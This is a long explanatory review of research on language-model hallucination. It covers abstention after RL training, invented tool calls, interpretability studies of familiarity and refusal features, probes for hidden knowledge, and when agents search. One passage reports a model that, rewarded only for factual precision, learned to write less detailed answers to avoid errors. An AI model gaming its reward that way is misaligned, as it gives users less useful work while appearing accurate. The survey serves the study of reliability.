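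The models rarely declined to answer even before training, when their average refusal rates were between 0% and 20%, and training reduced those rates further. On unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only "I don't know".

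| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary → mixed training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary → mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems: refused | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: refused | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K): right | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| 2023 competition problems: right | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model refused only 4% of the word problems when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, so it needed a larger share. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

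All of the factual questions are unanswerable, such as "where are all aliens located?", and all of the answerable tests are in mathematics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would get a perfect score on them. Shi and colleagues take the high refusal rates on these questions as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the data do not establish that. A manual check also found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini altered were not properly unanswerable. The mixed training must therefore sometimes have rewarded a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

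### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing a lot of doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain.

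Both models behind the 24% figure learned to reason by fine-tuning on traces from another model, so the figure does not directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. To measure that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model family with a published version from each stage of training. Overall, training after pretraining made the 8-billion-parameter model better at abstaining, except on questions with missing context. But the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made it worse at abstaining.

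Average abstention was almost the same among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, so a developer can't count on scale alone to fix the problem. The grader was a small model that matched human labels 88% of the time, which is good enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

### Invented tools

An agent also has to recognize when it lacks the right tool. If it makes up a clock function and reports the time the function supposedly returned, the user sees an answer that appears to have been looked up.

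In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a test around 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the first, the request names a tool, such as "get_restaurant_address", but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the only right response is to say that the task can't be done. Another language model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

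In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools, having it reason before each call, and tested it every 100 steps. As its score on the tasks rose, so did its rate of invented or misused tools. Rewarding the model for calling tools might have made it call them too readily, so the researchers repeated the experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The rates of invented and misused tools both rose again as the model got better at mathematics.

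| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tool offered | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool offered | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, with a prompt forbidding tools not provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

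The second and third versions used the same data, reward and settings, and differed only in whether the model reasoned before calling a tool. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is "most closely associated" with the reasoning step, but in the abstract in the conference record they describe "a causal relationship". The comparison of checkpoints supports the claim that this training caused the increase. The role of the reasoning step is less certain, because the model that called tools directly also learned much less. Its task score rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the reasoning version. For each 0.01 gained, hallucination when no tool was offered rose by about 1.1 points in the direct version and 2.4 in the reasoning version. Relative to the gain in task score, reasoning roughly doubled the side effect, whereas the raw increases differ by a factor of eight.

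A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the result. The reasoning version's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

The preference training used pairs of responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response admitted it and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one declined. This training helped far more than the prompt did, but it lost nearly half of the gain in task score. According to the abstract, reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but that conclusion is too strong to draw from two remedies tested on one 7-billion-parameter model.

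The test's design may also exaggerate the problem. In the first half, requests refer to a tool as if it existed, and in the second half, the prompt instructs reasoning models to think and then call functions. A model that has learned to follow such a format closely will do badly.

Newer models did much better when no tool was offered. Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 4.1% of cases with thinking off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests, which could easily be chance. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 5.1% to 8.8%. But when the models were offered an irrelevant tool, turning thinking on raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. Misuse of irrelevant tools is therefore common, but the near-total failure in the table is not typical of reasoning models.

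### Why some reasoning models recall more

These experiments mostly concern whether a model chooses to answer, and recall can change in the opposite direction. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without search, and found that the result depended on the sequence of training.

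| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
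| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's traces only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's traces only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Some of the losses come from failures to finish an answer properly. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, kept repeating the same flawed idea in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Other models contradicted their own traces. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered "Fred Hager". (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

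The comparison can't establish that the training sequence is the cause, because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models and the pairs differ in data, developer and size. For Qwen3-32B, which also gained, the "before" model uses the same weights with reasoning switched off.

Part of their evidence also looks like a mistake. They report training probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether it will answer correctly, and finding that the probes were less accurate in the models with only one kind of training. But nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, although random guessing on a yes-or-no prediction would be right about half the time.

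In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can improve recall, because they ran the training themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions it got wrong about facts that seemed to be absent from pretraining text. They then tested it on other facts that it had also failed to recall but that appear often in such text. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training questions could not give away the test answers.

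Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Accuracy started at zero because the test used only questions the model had missed, so a few lucky answers alone would raise it. But the low result for fine-tuning suggests that luck explains little of the gain.

The gain came mainly from training the model on fresh attempts. When the model learned from a fixed collection of its own correct attempts, accuracy reached only 2.4%. When training kept collecting new correct attempts as the model improved, accuracy reached 9.6%, almost as high as with full reinforcement learning. This may be why distilled models do worse at recall. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from one such model and found that in 80% of them it imitated self-correction, with words such as "wait", but never abandoned its first idea.

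They also compared eight pairs of released models, including much larger ones. On questions about medical codes, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. The gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5 when they prompted both models to work through the code hierarchy step by step, so DeepSeek-V3 had evidently stored many of the answers it missed.

None of this contradicts the findings on abstention, because Zhang and colleagues measure only accuracy.

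### A reward for factual steps

The same two models can rank in opposite orders on different factual tests. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared 12 models on three benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three, although Yao and colleagues found R1 better on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 45.2% of R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% of V3's. On HaluEval, where a model judges which of two answers is correct, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

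Some of the other HaluEval scores are hard to interpret. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters got 11.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score that low, but the model may often have failed to give a usable verdict.

Li and Ng propose three causes, each in the form of a theorem about right-or-wrong rewards:

- **Unstable updates.** If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, most attempts produce no update and a few produce a large one. The spread of the updates is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times their average size, which is 1 when *p* is 50% but about 10 when *p* is 1%.
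- **Forced randomness.** To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied outputs, and many of these will be false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets a reward of zero, so nothing in the training moves it away from that answer.

These are good reasons why training might be slow or get stuck. They explain less well why hallucination increases, since a model stuck on a wrong answer may have given that answer before training began. The theorems also don't treat abstention separately.

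Their remedy, which does not depend on the theorems, adds a reward for the reasoning itself. It scores each sentence of the trace against Wikipedia passages as 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. It then adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. A trace with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted receives 0.25, or 1.25 if the final answer is also right. The method also adjusts the updates sentence by sentence, so a true sentence can become more probable even when the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

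After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.4% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, up from 38.2%, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Its accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, but that benchmark builds on HotpotQA, which also supplied training questions. Standard GRPO on the same data produced lower scores on both HaluEval and mathematics, so the factual reward seems to have helped beyond the effect of the extra training.

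Researchers at Meta report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that rewarding factual precision alone led a model to write less detailed or less relevant answers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. A reward that combined precision with detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests of long answers and made the answers 23% more detailed.

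Most of the training experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none trained a leading commercial model both with and without a right-or-wrong reward. OpenAI's SimpleQA results do show that a reasoning model can abstain often, because gpt-5-thinking-mini did, unlike o4-mini. Both models were trained to reason, so something else must explain the difference, quite possibly a change in what that training rewarded.

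## Evidence from inside the model

Training experiments show that a model's readiness to guess can change, but they don't show how this happens. Other researchers study the calculations between the question and the answer to find out whether a model that states something false had any internal sign that it lacked the fact, and whether that sign affected its answer.

### Reading and changing activations

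As a model processes text, each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called *activations*, depend on the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher records the activations for many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The weights define a *direction*, and the sum measures how far the activations extend along it. A common score for probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

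A probe can find only what its labels describe. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of *features*, each with its own direction:

activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Its training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given text, so a feature often corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers choose the name by reading the texts that activate the feature.

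Neither method shows that the model uses the information. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers change the activations while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, and *ablation* removes a direction or a component. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) looks for neurons behind invented references. It silences the suspected neurons, amplifies them, and silences the same number of random neurons for comparison. It also checks that the output is still correctly formatted, because a broken model might also invent fewer citations.

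### Familiar names and the default to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active almost exclusively on one of the two groups.

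Some features separated the groups across all four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished *12 Angry Men* from *20 Angry Men*. Unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown. The features came from the model before it was trained for chat, so chat training seems to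 have attached refusals to an existing familiarity signal. The steering was strong, at about twice the size of the activations, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. Certain attention heads (parts of the attention layers) normally carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, these heads attended less to the name, even when the model knew the name. A weak familiarity signal could therefore make the model fail to recall a fact as well as decline to answer, so knowledge and the decision to answer are not fully separate inside the model.

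A model can be familiar with a name but lack the fact in question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features, traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the results by intervening in the real model.

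Haiku does not recognize the name Michael Batkin. When it continued a sentence about him without its assistant role, it wrote "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it had no definitive record of him. Features related to sport promoted naming one, but a group labelled "can't answer" promoted the apology and outweighed them. Features that are active in assistant conversations generally feed into the "can't answer" group, so declining is the default. "Unknown name" features add to that input. With Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

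| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
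| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy question most resembles an everyday error. Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous deep-learning paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Apparently his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title. Batson, one of the study's authors, was not familiar enough, so Haiku declined to answer. The interventions don't show whether Haiku had stored any of Karpathy's real papers, so this could be a recall failure rather than a missing fact.

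This account could also explain why models in the HalluHard side experiment handled invented artworks better than obscure real ones. A real name may be just familiar enough to suppress a refusal. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives a more extreme example of familiarity without accuracy. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its familiarity features still works on this false belief.

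The evidence for the default-refusal account comes from a few selected examples where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to use interventions that were strong compared with the features' normal activity, and strengthening "unknown name" did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

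### Late signals to abstain

A model may also need to decline to answer for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

Before each model wrote anything, researchers subtracted its score for the most likely token to begin an abstention from its score for the most likely token to begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still gave answering a higher score than abstaining on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

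Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the components responsible and found that a median of 5.2% of each model's components had a clear role. On unanswerable questions, the preference for answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The signals to abstain mostly came later and were often too weak to reverse this preference.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default and familiarity switches that default off. The studies used different models and different kinds of questions, so both could be right. In both accounts, an answering pathway competes with an abstaining one, and the model can give a false answer even when the abstaining pathway is active.

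Interventions gave mixed support to the idea of early pressure and late correction. Moderately amplifying the components that favoured abstention cut wrongly attempted answers by about a third, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components thought to favour answering switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of the expected effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, besides favouring answering, these components help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

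A small classifier that used the identified components as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference. Using the same number of random components instead gave almost no improvement. Much of the useful information is therefore present in the models but has too little influence on their output.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented names from real ones, yet lowers the scores of the tokens that would begin a refusal. When the model was asked about the capital of "Norlandia", a reading of layer 25 already gave about 99% probability to "Nor", a fragment of the invented name. Evidently, several directions can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, but only some lead the model to decline.

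### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

The studies above concern questions a model should probably decline. Other researchers have studied why models give wrong answers to questions they can answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) first tested what three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew, asking each model every trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and set aside the rest.

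The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. One told the model to be factual and precise, and another used the voice of a character who wanted to learn. A third described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and included spelling mistakes. The "snowballing" version began with three wrong answers to other questions. Even the instruction to be factual caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, changed its answer to the Arctic fox.

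Next, they added another instruction to be factual and precise, "regardless of any issues in the text", and counted how many errors this corrected. The table gives the range across three models and two question sets.

| Introduction | Known facts answered wrongly | Errors on known facts corrected | Errors on unknown facts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be factual | 4–12% | 17–34% | 2% |
| Character's request | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
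| Alice and Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

A new prompt can recover only facts that the model has stored, so errors caused by missing facts need a different remedy. The comparison is partly circular, however, because Simhi and colleagues chose the known facts by finding questions that the models could answer under another prompt. Also, in the first row, the instruction that corrected some errors was almost the same as the one that had caused them. This suggests that small changes in wording can make an answer right or wrong, not that telling a model to be accurate reliably corrects errors.

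In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) further tested the distinction between errors on known and unknown facts by steering the model, which means changing its activations. They reasoned that steering can recover a fact only if the model has stored it. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22% and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. This gap supports the distinction, although steering must occasionally produce a lucky guess.

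Activations contain some information about the type of error. In the 2024 study, probes classified answers as correct, errors despite knowledge or errors from ignorance. They were right 60–70% of the time with the snowballing introduction and about 50% with the others, compared with 33% for guessing. This is too unreliable for deciding whether a system should retry a question or search the web.

### Wrong answers given with high certainty

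A natural safeguard is to have a model abstain or search when its confidence is low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have low confidence when they make errors on facts they know. It used the Alice and Bob introduction and one in which a child asks for help with a school project. It measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly.

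For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts still scored above it. In a later count, Simhi and colleagues found 9–43%. With the child's request, about 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 50%, and about 20% of the errors by the version trained to follow instructions had one of at least 90%.

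Confident errors occurred on the same questions under different introductions more often than chance would predict, so they were not just noise. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by probability, 27% of the TriviaQA questions that Llama got confidently wrong under at least one of two introductions were confidently wrong under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the figure was about 4%.

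For such questions, a model can store the right answer yet give a wrong one with little sign of doubt. Asking it to abstain when unsure won't help, and repeating the question may produce the same error. The percentages cover only errors on facts the models had answered correctly six times out of six, so they don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use.

### Facts a model holds but does not generate

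The six-question test can't detect a fact that a model has stored but never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such *hidden knowledge* by comparing what a model writes with what a probe can read from its activations. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three ways of scoring six possible answers.

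| Possible answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

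The model's output strongly favoured BMW, while the probe ranked the two correct answers highest. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned this fact from its training labels.

The researchers repeated the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each of three models. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

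For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the sampled answers by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had not produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

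Gekhman and colleagues say that a model "perfectly knows" an answer when the probe ranks it first, which is a lenient standard. In the Volvo example, the probe scored even the top answer below 0.5, so it rated all six answers as more likely wrong than right. A single grading mistake can also change whether a question counts as perfectly known.

Even so, hidden knowledge shows that a model can fail to recall a fact and that more attempts do not always help. Reasoning before answering recovers some stored facts, but the *Inside-Out* experiments did not include it. Teaching a model to abstain would prevent false answers to these questions but would not recover the facts. A web search is the simpler solution for a user who just wants to know who makes the bus.

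### What probes actually detect

Developers could use probes to warn users about likely errors, and researchers have trained some probes to predict whether a question needs a tool. But a high AUROC does not prove that a probe detects whether a statement is true. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that models encode information about the truth of their answers, but that a probe trained on one task works on another only if both need similar skills. This is evidence against a single truth signal that works for every question.

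A probe may instead detect that a model is recalling something. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that hallucinations based on real associations with the subject produce activations that largely overlap with those of correct answers, so standard detectors miss them. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like one of these. Hallucinations without such associations form distinct clusters and are much easier to detect.

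Another possibility is that a probe mainly detects how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of other models. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on standard tests. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. A probe that succeeds on such a test may therefore reveal nothing specific to the model it examines.

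The test data can also inflate results. Servedio (2025) points out that many studies used artificial statements instead of text the model had written. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 models and included a control that saw only the text of the prompt. If this control scores well, a detector may have learned only how the prompts for true and false answers differ in wording. On answers the models generated during the test, two probes trained with labels reached an average AUROC of 0.879 on one benchmark, while every method without labels stayed near chance. Probes can therefore detect a real signal, but less generally than some early results suggested.

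### Attempts to replicate "hallucination neurons"

Finding neurons that predict hallucinations does not necessarily provide a way to control hallucinations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that hallucinations can be predicted from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, and that changing these neurons affected over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model should not.

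*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested whether hallucination neurons cause factual errors. Silencing them in three models raised the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, a change consistent with chance. The paper concludes that the neurons are useful markers of hallucination but that the causes are spread more widely. This does not directly contradict the original finding, which concerned over-compliance.

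*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) was more successful with two other models. The neurons again predicted hallucinations, and changing them had a larger effect than changing random neurons in the same layers. But further checks indicated that other neurons could play the same role. The replications therefore support using neurons to detect hallucinations more strongly than they support the idea that developers could prevent hallucinations by switching off a small set of neurons.

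### Where reasoning traces might matter

Most of the experiments on internal causes used small models and short answers. Haiku had to name a sport in one word, the 2024 study of errors despite knowledge limited answers to five tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues took their main measurement before the model generated its first token. Such measurements may reveal little about a model that writes a long reasoning trace, where doubt can turn into confidence, as it did in gpt-oss-20b's trace about John Mylopoulos.

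One possible explanation, based on the default-refusal account, is that each invented detail strengthens the features that mark an answer as known, until they suppress the model's tendency to decline. Researchers could test this by recording those features throughout a trace, then weakening them near the end to see whether the model returns to saying "I don't know".

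## Experiments on when agents choose to search

Most of the experiments on reasoning traces and activations tested models without search tools. When an agent can search, whether it should depends on how reliable its memory is, how reliable the search is, how much time and money a search takes, and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What a search is worth

In an example with invented figures, an agent answers correctly 85% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. Each correct answer earns one point, and each search subtracts 0.1 points for time and fees.

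| Penalty for an error | Expected score from memory | Expected score with a search | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | Memory |
| 1 | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.70 | Equal |
| 3 | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.50 | Search |

The agent's memory and the search engine are the same in every row, so whether the agent should look things up depends only on the scoring. Searching raises the expected score when the gain in accuracy multiplied by (1 + penalty) is greater than the deduction for searching. The gain here is 0.05 and the deduction is 0.1, so the penalty has to be above 1.

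This calculation treats all questions alike, but an agent can decide whether to search on each question separately. Suppose the 85% comes from 80 questions that the agent always gets right and 20 that it gets right a quarter of the time. If it searches only on those 20, it makes 20 searches and gets 98 of the 100 questions right. Its average score is then 0.96 with no penalty and 0.90 with a penalty of 3, which beats both columns of the table under either scoring rule. An agent that can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong therefore gains much more than one that follows a fixed policy.

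Agents can miss this ideal by searching too often or too rarely. Searching too often mostly wastes time and money, although a bad search result can also lead the agent to abandon a correct answer. Searching too rarely causes false statements more directly, but only when the agent answers instead of abstaining.

### Errors with and without lookup in ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *ReAct*. Their method, also called ReAct, prompts a model to repeatedly write a thought, call a tool and read the result. They gave Google's PaLM-540B a Wikipedia tool. The model could request the first five sentences of a page, find a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. For comparison, they removed the tool calls and results from the prompt, so that the model reasoned from memory.

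The researchers tested both versions on HotpotQA, where each question combines facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. They then classified 50 wrong answers from each version by hand.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Reasoning from memory | Reasoning with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
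| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 28% | 29% |

Lookup eliminated made-up facts from this sample, but overall accuracy was slightly lower with it, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. The model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches, which Yao and colleagues counted as faulty reasoning. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, lookup raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%. Right answers were also less likely to rest on made-up facts or reasoning with lookup, at 6% compared with 14% from memory, in a sample of 50 right HotpotQA answers from each version.

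Combining memory and search worked best. In one combination, the model answered each question 21 times from memory and searched Wikipedia only if its most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts. This method scored 34.2% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER, compared with 33.4% and 60.4% for taking the most common answer without searching. The reverse method searched first and fell back on memory if the search produced no answer within a set number of steps. It scored 35.1% on HotpotQA and 62.0% on FEVER.

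The first of these combinations, an early rule for deciding when to search, treats disagreement between a model's own answers as a sign of missing knowledge. It would miss errors like those Simhi and colleagues found, where a model gives the same wrong answer with high certainty.

Every worked example in ReAct's prompt included searches, so its results don't show whether a model would choose to search without such examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the method's gains on planning tasks came from the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from mixing reasoning with action. That critique concerns planning, so it doesn't undermine ReAct's comparison of factual errors.

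### Search decisions in five commercial products

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether commercial models search when they should. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Half were about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the researchers knew, was after the models' training data ended. An example is which precious metal's price had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were common-knowledge questions, such as which international agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

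Each of the five models could choose whether to use its own company's search tool. The table shows the three models whose results are easiest to interpret.

| Model | Searched on common knowledge | Searched on recent news | News: right | News: wrong | News: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 1.5% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | 11% | 47% |

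GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came close to the ideal of searching only when necessary. Mistral Small used search well but rarely. It searched on 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results and got 38 of those right. Without searching, it answered 42 of the other 152 correctly, got 20 wrong and abstained on 90.

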